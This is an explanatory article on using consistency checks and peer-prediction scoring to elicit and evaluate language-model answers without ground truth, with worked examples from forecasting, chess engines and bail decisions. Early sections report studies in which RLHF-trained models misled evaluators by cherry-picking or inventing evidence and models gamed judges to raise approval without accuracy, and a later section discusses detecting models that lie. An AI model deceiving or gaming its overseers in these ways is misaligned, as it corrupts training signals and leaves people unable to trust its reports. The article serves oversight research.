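# Consistency checks among a model's answers as elicitation without ground truth

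## Scoring answers that nobody can check

A consistency check tests whether a language model's answers to related questions could all be correct. People use these checks when they cannot look up or work out the right answers themselves. Suppose a model gives a bridge a 10% chance of failing this year and a 5% chance of failing at some point in the next ten years, including this one. At least one of those figures must be wrong, and you can tell without knowing anything about the bridge. Part of the theory behind these checks comes from peer prediction, a method from economics for paying people for honest reports on matters that nobody can verify.

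Answers that nobody can check lack ground truth, meaning a correct answer or later outcome against which someone could score them directly. A sum has ground truth, and so does a weather forecast once the forecast day is over. Much of the training of language models involves giving each answer a numerical reward and adjusting the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Without ground truth, an overseer, either a person or another model, has to set the reward by judging the answer. If the overseer knows less about the question than the model does, it rewards whatever looks right, so the model can get a high reward by being persuasive as well as by being right.

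### What approval pays for

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. They trained models on questions about long passages and on programming tasks, with rewards that imitated human approval. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, which is roughly as much as the human evaluators checked. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely changed correctness. In one of the question-answering set-ups, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence, and some of their arguments were internally consistent but untrue, which weakens the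 case for using consistency to detect falsehood.

Model judges have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model judge its own answers to grade-school maths problems, without the reference answers, and trained it towards the answers it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while its accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly. These numbers come from a deliberately harsh setting, in which the model could not write out its reasoning. With written reasoning it was right far more often, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to about 0.1. Some shrinkage of this kind follows from arithmetic. If *a* is accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects,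 then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*,

which cannot exceed 1 − *a*. A judge can only be fooled as often as the model is wrong, so the exposure is greatest on hard questions, where people most want the oversight.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found much the same across twelve pairings of small models with judges. Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where he logged it, but average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04. In a control that rewarded correct answers, the larger of his two models showed a detectable gain and the smaller showed none. The smaller model's flat accuracy may therefore be due more to the short training run than to the judge.

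In training, accepting a wrong answer is also a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, whereas accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine. More persuasive answers can even be less accurate. In experiments with 76,977 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive about politics also made their claims less accurate.

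### Proper scoring rules

When an outcome will eventually be known, statisticians can use a scoring rule to encourage honest forecasts. The rule pays a forecaster according to the probabilities she stated and what then happened. It is strictly proper if she maximises her expected payment only by stating the probabilities she believes.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster ln *p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to the event that occurred. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or about −0.61. Saying 90% lowers it to about −0.76, because the rule penalizes her heavily if the day is dry, and saying 50% lowers it to about −0.69. The scores are negative because the logarithm of a fraction is negative, but adding a constant to every score can make these positive without changing the incentives. Other plausible-looking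 rules can reward exaggeration. If the rule paid *p* itself, she would average 0.58 by reporting her true belief and 0.70 by claiming that rain was certain, so she would always claim certainty.

The formula takes the outcome as an input, so someone has to see whether it rained. For many questions, no outcome is available. A restaurant's quality, for example, has no official value. Sometimes only one person knows the facts, or they will arrive too late to motivate anybody.

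### Peer prediction and the honest equilibrium

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, kept the scoring rule but replaced the outcome with another person's report. Economists had already shown in theory that correlations between people's private information can be used to elicit it. The article turned this into a procedure for product reviews and named it the peer-prediction method.

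Each rater tries a product and gets a private signal, here a good or bad impression. She reports only that impression, not a probability, to the centre that runs the scheme. The centre treats her report as evidence about the product and uses it to update its forecast of whether a second rater, the reference rater, will report "good" or "bad". It then pays the first rater by the logarithmic rule, based on the probability that the updated forecast gave to the reference rater's actual report.

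The article's own example shows why this differs from paying people to agree. Half of all products are high quality and leave a good impression 85% of the time; the rest do so 45% of the time. Overall, then, 65% of impressions are good. A rater who has had a bad impression should think worse of the product, but she should still expect the next rater to report "good" with probability 0.54. If the centre paid for matching reports, she would do better to hide her bad experience. Under peer prediction, a report of "bad" commits her to the forecast 0.54 and a report of "good" commits her to 0.71. Miller and colleagues compute her expected scores as

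honest: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

false: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

so the truth pays better. The same sum for a rater with a good impression gives about −0.60 for honesty and −0.66 for a lie. The method needs one thing from the signals, which is that different signals imply different odds for the other person's report. If a bad impression said nothing about what the next rater will report, no payment based on that report could reward her for revealing it.

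The calculation also assumed that the reference rater was honest, which is why the result is stated as an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each reporter, from which no reporter gains by changing only her own. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a rater who alone departs from it does worse. Strictness matters because honesty would be an equilibrium even under a flat fee, where nobody could gain by changing her report but nobody would have a reason to be honest.

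In an honest equilibrium, therefore, no reporter can expect to gain by lying if the others tell the truth. This doesn't guarantee that the reporters will reach that equilibrium rather than another that the same rule allows, which may be dishonest. It also offers no direct protection against a group that changes its story together, because it rules out gains only for one person acting alone. For suspicious patterns of that kind, the article suggests hiring an outside expert to evaluate the product, which brings in some ground truth after all. Honesty here means reporting one's own signal, which may not match the product's true quality. A diner who has a bad meal at an excellent restaurant is honest when she reports a bad meal.

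Another weakness, which matters a good deal for language models, is that the centre has to know roughly what the rater knows about the other reports. Suppose an employee has her own view of a project and a good idea of what her boss thinks of it. If her score depends on the boss's report, she has a reason to shift her answer towards the boss's opinion. Miller and colleagues note that no scoring function can then recover her own view cleanly.

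### From reporters to queries

Consistency checks carry this scheme over to a model by letting its answers to different queries stand in for different people's reports.

| Peer prediction among people | Consistency check on a model |
|---|---|
| A reporter | A query: one question put to a model in one context, with the answer it returns |
| Her private signal | What the model has computed about the question |
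| Her report | The answer the model gives |
| The centre's forecast of one report from another | A relation that correct answers must satisfy, or an estimate of how well one answer predicts another |
| Her payment | A consistency reward, computed without ground truth |

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) makes a version of this translation precise, with whole models as the reporters. It treats a model's private answer as its signal. An honest report gives that answer unchanged, while a deceptive report transforms it first, for example by swapping "yes" and "no". The paper scores each answer by how much it helps a separate model predict the others. Under that score, honesty by everyone is again an equilibrium, provided that all parties start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any answers. Qiu and colleagues call the shared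 prior unrealistic, and they show that a large and varied pool of participants can approximately replace it. Their training experiment used four copies of a single model, which are less independent of one another than a panel of separate diners would be.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, raters in the original scheme make separate mistakes because each has her own evening at the restaurant, whereas one model's answers all come from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can all be wrong in the same way. Second, in equilibrium, no reporter gains by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. But training a model on one kind of question can shift its answers to many others at the same time, so its "reporters" may well change strategy together. These differences don't make the checks useless, but the guarantees from economics do not simply transfer.

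The value of a second report depends on its source. The easiest to get is the same model's answer to a logically related question. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, whatever the true odds are. The relation is exact and the overseer needs no statistics about how answers usually correlate, but somebody has to find a relation that applies.

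An overseer can also ask the same question of another instance, a second copy of the model running with its own context. Both instances have the same weights and therefore the same false beliefs, so their agreement is weak evidence of truth. Comparing them is better for detecting answers that vary between contexts, such as guesses or stories made up on the spot.

Judges from different model families can make the same errors, which limits the benefit of using a judge with different training. Zhou showed the wrong answers from his training run to judges from three model families. All three accepted 581 of them (55%), compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a jury of judges preserves doubts its members share, and that the trained model then refuses to answer because of those doubts.

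Changing the order of work helped far more in Zhou's experiments. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but this fell to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer first, with the other answer still in view. I think committing first made the judge produce a second report instead of an opinion about the existing one. A judge that answers independently will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its own error rate limits how many wrong answers it accepts. That limit is low on grade-school maths, but it may offer no protection on questions the judge cannot answer.

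### Errors and lies

Suppose a model reviews a company's accounts and states that the company has enough cash to cover the debts due this year. When asked separately for the figures, it gives cash of 40 million and debts of 55 million. At least one answer is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which or why. The model may have made an honest error, such as misreading a table or comparing the figures incorrectly, and reported what it computed. Or it may have lied by computing the shortfall and reporting something else. Chance can also cause contradictions, since models usually pick their words partly at random and may contradict themselves when someone merely repeats the question.

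An overseer would respond to these cases differently. An arithmetic slip calls for improving the model's arithmetic, while a lie casts doubt on everything else the model reported about the company, including answers that passed every check. In Qiu and colleagues' terms, an error is in the signal and a lie is in the step from signal to report, but the overseer sees only the report.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could still help to catch lies, assuming that a model finds it easier to be consistent when it is telling the truth. This is plausible, because a truthful model can answer each new question from what it has computed, while a lying one must also work out what its false story implies and keep to it. The amount of extra work surely depends on the lie and on the model, and a capable model may need very little to maintain a simple lie. Honest mistakes can also be just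 as consistent as true answers. If a model's training texts all give the same wrong date for a battle, the model can repeat that date in every context, and give an age for the general that fits it, without lying.

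## Testing related answers for logic and probability

To build a consistency check, an overseer chooses a base question and writes one or more others whose correct answers must be related to the base answer in a known way. The overseer then asks the model each question separately and tests whether its answers satisfy that relation. For example, if the base question is whether a senator will win re-election, the second could be whether she will fail to win it, and the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

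Fluri and colleagues give the general form. Call the questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and their correct answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, which nobody needs to know. A check pairs a relation *R* among questions with a relation *S* among answers such that

*R*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *S*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

In the senator example, *R* means that the second question negates the first, and *S* means that the two probabilities sum to 1. The overseer substitutes the model's answers for the *y*s. If the questions satisfy *R* but the answers violate *S*, at least one answer is wrong. Answers that satisfy *S* may still all be wrong, because false answers can be consistent with each other.

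### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues began with chess engines, which play far better than any person. Anyone can see whether an engine won a game, but people cannot reliably judge whether its evaluation of a single position is correct. But a beginner can use the rules of chess to check whether its evaluations of related positions are consistent. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win, so the evaluation shouldn't change. If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation either.

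The main engine tested, Leela Chess Zero, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). On 200,000 positions without pawns, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. On 400,000 forced moves, the corresponding figures were 6.3% and 0.01%. In one position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's winning chance at 68%, then at 0% after the move it had recommended. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random queries is weak evidence that bad failures are hard to find.

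Their forecasting test used 380 questions and two OpenAI models, now several generations old. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to write the opposite question first and then answer both together.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
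| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt nearly eliminated the negation failures but did not improve results on the other checks. The increases in the last column are small in absolute terms (five more violations of Bayes' rule among 51 sets of questions), so they are better evidence that the improvement did not transfer than that the prompt did harm. Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times and found that chance variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

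The Bayes' rule score was the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 counted as a strong violation, whereas forecasts for an event and its negation counted as one only if their sum missed 100% by more than 20 points. The table therefore doesn't show that Bayes' rule is the hardest relation to satisfy. Later work replaced these scores with a common unit, partly for this reason.

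The legal tests looked for decisions that no theory of justice could support. GPT-3.5-turbo decided on bail for 1,560 real defendants, and again after the researchers had made each criminal record better or worse in ten ways. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted bail on a worse one. A smaller model that predicted human rights violations was fairly stable when the researchers reworded a random fact of the case, but half of its "no violation" decisions flipped when they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily.

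### Ten relations among forecasts

Forecasting is a convenient field for testing the checks themselves because ground truth is unavailable when the model answers but becomes available later. Researchers can then check whether consistent forecasters were also accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) automated the whole procedure in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took 242 base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

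GPT-4o turned the base questions into tuples, small groups of logically linked questions. When a tuple needed two base questions, a language model first rated how sensible the combination was, to avoid unrelated pairs such as SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected tuples that lacked the intended relation. Such errors can be hard to spot. For example, "At least half of the world's people will live in Asia in 2050" implies "Asia will have at least three billion people in 2050" only if the world population is at least six billion by then. Without this filtering, the overseer could blame the model for a mistake in the question.

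The ten checks are as follows, with *P*, *Q* and *R* standing both for events and for the probabilities that the model gives them.

| Check | Questions in the tuple | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P*; not *P* | The two sum to 1 |
| Paraphrase | *P*; *P* in other words | The two are equal |
| Consequence | *P*; something that *P* implies | The second is at least as high |
| And-or | *P*; *Q*; both; at least one | *P* + *Q* = both + at least one |
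| And | *P*; *Q*; both | "Both" is no higher than either, and no lower than *P* + *Q* − 1 |
| Or | *P*; *Q*; at least one | "At least one" is no lower than either, and no higher than *P* + *Q* |
| But | *P*; *Q* without *P*; at least one | At least one = *P* + (*Q* without *P*) |
| Conditional | *P*; *Q* given *P*; both | *P* × (*Q* given *P*) = both |
| Double conditional | *P*; *Q* given *P*; *R* given both; all three | The first three multiply to the fourth |
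| Expected evidence | *P*; *Q*; *P* given *Q*; *P* given not *Q* | *P* = *Q* × (*P* given *Q*) + (1 − *Q*) × (*P* given not *Q*) |

The and-or rule corrects for double counting. If the chance of rain is 60% on Saturday, 50% on Sunday and 40% on both days, the chance of rain on at least one day must be 70%, because adding 60 and 50 counts the 40% twice. Under the conditional rule, if a bill has a 50% chance of passing, and a court would have a 40% chance of striking it down if it passed, the chance that it passes and is then struck down must be 20%.

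Conservation of expected evidence requires a forecaster's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after learning some piece of news, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose she gives a party a 30% chance of winning an election, and puts the chance of a tax rise at 80% if it wins and 20% if it loses. Her forecast of a tax rise today must then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. A forecast of 60% would be inconsistent with her other answers.

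### Incoherence as a sure loss

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected this property to betting in the 1930s. In the betting version, each forecast is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and a trader can buy or sell as many tickets as she likes. A Dutch book is a combination of these bets that makes money for her whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it.

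One half of the theorem follows from expected profit. If a single distribution produces all the prices, every combination of bets has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so none can make a profit in every outcome. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, illustrate the other half with a model's forecasts of a stock's next daily return. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of less than one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to one or the other. Suppose these are the prices of tickets that each pay 1 if the event happens. A trader buys the first two tickets for a total of 0.7833 and sells the third for 0.8167. She keeps the difference of 0.0334 whatever happens, because if the return lands in the range, one of her tickets pays the 1 she owes on the ticket she sold, and if it lands outside,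 none of the tickets pays.

The theorem concerns the whole set of forecasts, so checks on small groups can miss a violation. If a model gives three rival candidates a 40% chance each, any two add up to 80%, which is possible, but all three add up to 120%. Andrews and Sarkar catch such cases with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, which finds the largest profit per unit staked that a trader can guarantee by betting across all the events at once. Andrews had earlier proposed this use of the theorem in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). This profit can be calculated without knowing the outcome, so it doesn't measure accuracy. For example, no Dutch book is possible against a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

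With fixed prices, the trader could repeat her bet for ever and make an unlimited profit, so any measure needs some way to bound it. Andrews and Sarkar cap the amount staked. Paleka and colleagues instead let the price move as she trades. Moving the price of an event from *p*₀ to *p* earns her ln *p* − ln *p*₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *p*₀) if it does not, which is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the difference between two forecasts. Their arbitrage score is the largest total profit that she can guarantee on a tuple. For negation, if the model gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its negation, the score is

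*V* = −2 ln( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) ).

When the forecasts sum to 1, the square roots are *a* and 1 − *a*, and the score is zero. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are √0.2 ≈ 0.447 and √0.3 ≈ 0.548, which sum to 0.995 and give a score of about 0.01. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, both square roots are √0.24 ≈ 0.490, and the score is about 0.04.

The 0.04 is the profit the trader makes by moving both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. If the event happens, she loses ln 0.6 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.182 on the first question. She gains ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 ≈ 0.223 on the second, because she raised the probability of the correct answer, "no", from 0.4 to 0.5. Her profit is the difference, about 0.041, and by symmetry she makes the same if the event does not happen.

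Doubling the excess over 100% roughly quadruples the score. The score is also higher when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057, more than forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, although both pairs miss 100% by 10 points. This seems right because confusing 1% with 11% is usually a worse mistake than confusing 50% with 40%. Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as failed if it scores 0.01 or more.

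Their second measure, the frequentist score, allows for noise. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. Even a perfect simulation would produce small inconsistencies by chance, and more of them for events near 50%. The score divides the inconsistency by the size of this chance variation. For negation it is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

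|*a* + *b* − 1| / √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)).

A tuple fails if its score is above 0.129, a limit that a forecaster with 400 simulations would exceed about 1% of the time. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass, and 0.5 and 0.6 fail, so the limits for the two scores allow nearly the same amount of inconsistency.

### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on eight language models, with and without written reasoning. Most forecasters answered 5,000 tuples, 500 for each check, but the expensive o1-preview answered only 50 per check. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The results do not cover forecasters that scored worse than this, which the researchers excluded because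 models that were both inaccurate and inconsistent would have inflated the correlation between accuracy and consistency.

With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.85 for the frequentist score on the forecasting-site questions, but only 0.49 for the arbitrage score on the news questions. The conditional check did best, with arbitrage-score correlations of 0.92 on the first set and 0.71 on the second. Other checks were poor guides to accuracy. The "or" check had correlations of 0.14 and −0.24, and the negation check had 0.60 on one set but −0.36 on the other, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

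The lower combined figure comes from twelve forecasters, several of which are the same model with a different prompt. Even if all twelve were independent, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten. Better models may also be better at both forecasting and answering consistently. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated Brier scores with error rates on a general knowledge test and got 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. All four combined consistency measures correlated more strongly with Brier scores, which suggests they measure something more specific than general ability, though the sample is small.

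Some checks are also easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks perfectly. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional checks tracked accuracy more closely.

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve it. The arbitrage calculation also produces corrected forecasts, which are the prices at which the trader finishes. Paleka and colleagues used these in a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a base model the original question and some related ones, calculates the corrected forecasts, and returns the one for the original question. The correction can be repeated, with each round starting from the last round's forecasts. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on the news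 questions after four rounds with each of three checks.

| Check used for the correction | Violation of that check, before → after | Violation of the conditional check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the check it targeted. Correcting for negation doubled the violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate, while correcting for expected evidence slightly reduced those violations and slightly improved accuracy. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on checks it does not target. They could not test all ten corrections together over several rounds because they estimated that four rounds would cost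 about $2,500 per question.

A correction with a guaranteed profit can still make individual forecasts worse, because the guarantee covers the total score on a tuple, not each forecast in it. In the example with two forecasts of 0.6, if the event happens, moving both to 0.5 makes the first forecast worse but improves the forecast for the negation by more. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question, so it can return the forecast that got worse and discard the one that improved.

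*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with an example in which a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Setting both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong. It is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

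To solve this, they gave a second model the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers. They trained it to reconcile the forecasts of GPT-5.1, which had access to web search, and tested it on 1,587 questions. Inconsistency fell by 82–90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%. However, the training rewarded accuracy on real outcomes as well as consistency, so the result relies on ground truth and cannot show that consistency alone would have produced the gain. Two methods that did not use this training removed every violation. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, but using a language model that had not been trained for the task made it 4.0% worse.

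### Newer models

Newer models still give incoherent answers, but finding the incoherence can take harder or less convenient questions. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model was given 60 days of past returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events on the next trading day, each in a separate session. A trader betting against these probabilities would have been guaranteed a profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked with the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20 cents with the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores, which measure accuracy, differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in largely the same order as coherence did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Several of the models had training data from after the forecast dates. If they had memorized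 some of the returns, they would have been both more accurate and more coherent, so the correlation may overstate the link between accuracy and coherence.

Small changes in the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became significantly less coherent when it was told that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. A remark that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" was among the most damaging, and the worst remarks raised incoherence about tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also increased incoherence. Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical across all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events in one query, however, reduced the guaranteed profit almost to nothing. Since the model could make its numbers consistent when they were requested together, an overseer who wants a real test has to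 ask the questions separately.

The same researchers also asked about returns two, five and ten years after the forecast date. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar at all three horizons. Nobody can measure accuracy on those questions yet, but the coherence test works on them just as well.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a harder version of the expected evidence rule, in which they had to infer the condition from records. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and each has a record of past reports, some correct and some not. The model estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate queries, it estimates the chance that a particular newspaper is careful, the chance of closure if it is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless. The correct figures for these three are 0.258, 0.114 and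 0.374, so the chance of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. If a model is coherent, its direct estimate should match the same calculation done with its own three estimates, even if those estimates are wrong.

GPT-6.1 Sol came within 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent. Its average gap was about four and a half times that of GPT-6.1 Sol on the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference. The study had only 95 items common to all the models, so the ranking in the middle is uncertain.

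Every model passed the simplest checks. Their probabilities for the possible conditions typically summed to within two points of 100%. Yet in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the sum of GPT-5.1's forecasts for an event and its complement differed from 100% by about 22 points (root mean squared error). The most likely explanation is that the models got their evidence differently. Potash put everything relevant into the prompt, while GPT-5.1 searched the web separately for each question and could base the two forecasts on different articles.

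Potash also separated inconsistency that varies with a question's wording from inconsistency that persists across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. But when Potash asked the questions in three wordings, Gemini's gaps largely persisted, while GLM's mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency.

Within every model, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), partly because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A large gap is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but it does not provide a general rule for which estimate to use. When the two estimates clearly disagreed, the one assembled from parts was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

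## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another answer

Logical checks need questions whose correct answers constrain each other, and many questions aren't related to any others in this way. If two models each write a page on whether a piece of software is safe to release, logic doesn't determine how the pages must relate. The pages should still be statistically related, because both models examined the same software. An overseer can therefore score one page by how well it predicts the other, without knowing whether the software is safe.

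### From agreement to information

The simplest score is plain agreement, which gives a reporter 1 point if her answer matches another reporter's and 0 otherwise. It favours popular answers. In Miller and colleagues' example, two honest raters agree 62.5% of the time, but a rater who always answers "good" matches an honest rater 65% of the time, because 65% of impressions are good.

If the reporters answer many questions, the overseer can subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. Let *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ be two reporters' answers to question *k*. Each of them scores

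[*x*ₖ = *y*ₖ] − [*x*ₗ = *y*ₘ],

where *l* and *m* are two further questions, different from each other, and a bracket equals 1 if the answers in it match and 0 if they don't. Answers to unrelated questions match only because both reporters favour the same answers, so the second bracket estimates how much of the agreement is empty. Honest raters match on different products with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, which leaves them an average score of 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08. The rater who always says "good" now averages 0.65 − 0.65 = 0. The correction works only if the questions are similar enough for the answers to some of them to show what to expect on the others.

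Agreement also misses relations between answers that never match. If one model grades essays from A to F and another marks them out of 100, they never agree, but each grade is a good guide to the corresponding mark. Mutual information measures any such relation:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) ln [ *P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. *P*(*x*, *y*) is how often the pair occurs, and *P*(*x*)*P*(*y*) is how often it would occur if the two reporters' answers were unrelated. The total is zero for unrelated answers and positive otherwise. For the honest raters, the total is only about 0.015, because one person's impression of a product is a weak predictor of another person's.

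Mutual information is useful for elicitation because of the data processing inequality. If a reporter transforms her answer without looking at the question again, whether by making it vaguer, adding noise or lying, its mutual information with the other answer cannot rise. However, it stays the same under relabelling, such as swapping "good" and "bad" in every report.

To calculate mutual information, the overseer has to know how often each pair of answers occurs. A few hundred yes-or-no questions are enough to estimate that, but with page-long answers no pair ever occurs twice. A language model gets round this because it can assign a probability to any text. Let Pr(*y*) be the probability that a scorer gives to the second answer when it sees only the question, and Pr(*y* | *x*) the probability after it has seen the first answer too. The first answer then earns the gain in log probability,

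ln Pr(*y* | *x*) − ln Pr(*y*).

An answer that doubles the probability of the other answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that halves it scores −ln 2. If the scorer's probabilities are right, the average score over many questions is the mutual information between the two answers. The first term is the payment that Miller and colleagues proposed, with the scorer in place of the centre. The second term doesn't depend on *x*, so it doesn't change the reporter's incentives, but it stops a reporter from scoring high just because the other answer was easy to guess.

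### Source, target and scorer

Qiu and colleagues built their method on this gain. In each round, one participating model is the source, whose answer earns the score, and another is the target, whose answer the scorer tries to predict. The participants rotate through both roles. If *A*ₛ is the source's answer and *A*ₜ the target's, the source's total is

*S*ₛ = Σₜ Σⱼ [ ln Prⱼ(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − ln Prⱼ(*A*ₜ) ],

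where *t* runs over the other participants and *j* over the scorers. A target earns nothing in that role. But each model gives only one answer, which serves in both roles, so it can't save its good answers for the rounds that pay.

The scorer's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. It shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the current question with the source's answer as Alice's. The researchers insert the target's actual answer as Bob's and record the probability the scorer assigns to it. They repeat this with a prompt that leaves Alice out, and the difference between the two log probabilities is the score. Because the participants' written reasoning makes up most of the text, the score depends mainly on how well one line of reasoning predicts another, and much less on the few words that state the conclusion.

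Under the incentive theorem, which assumes a shared prior, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any participant more.

The proof that nobody gains by lying alone assumes that the scorer treats every answer as honest. If the source reports something other than its private answer, the scorer forecasts the target from a false report. The source's average loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the right forecast and the wrong one, which measures how far apart they are and is never negative. The proof then compares honesty with other equilibria using the data processing inequality. The average honest score is a sum of mutual informations between private answers. The reports in any other equilibrium are transformations of those answers, so their mutual information can't be higher. It can be equal, so a relabelled equilibrium may tie with the honest one.

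The scorers could lie too. Qiu and colleagues define a reward for them, based on the logarithmic scoring rule, but didn't use it in their experiments because their scorers were small models they had no particular reason to suspect of lying.

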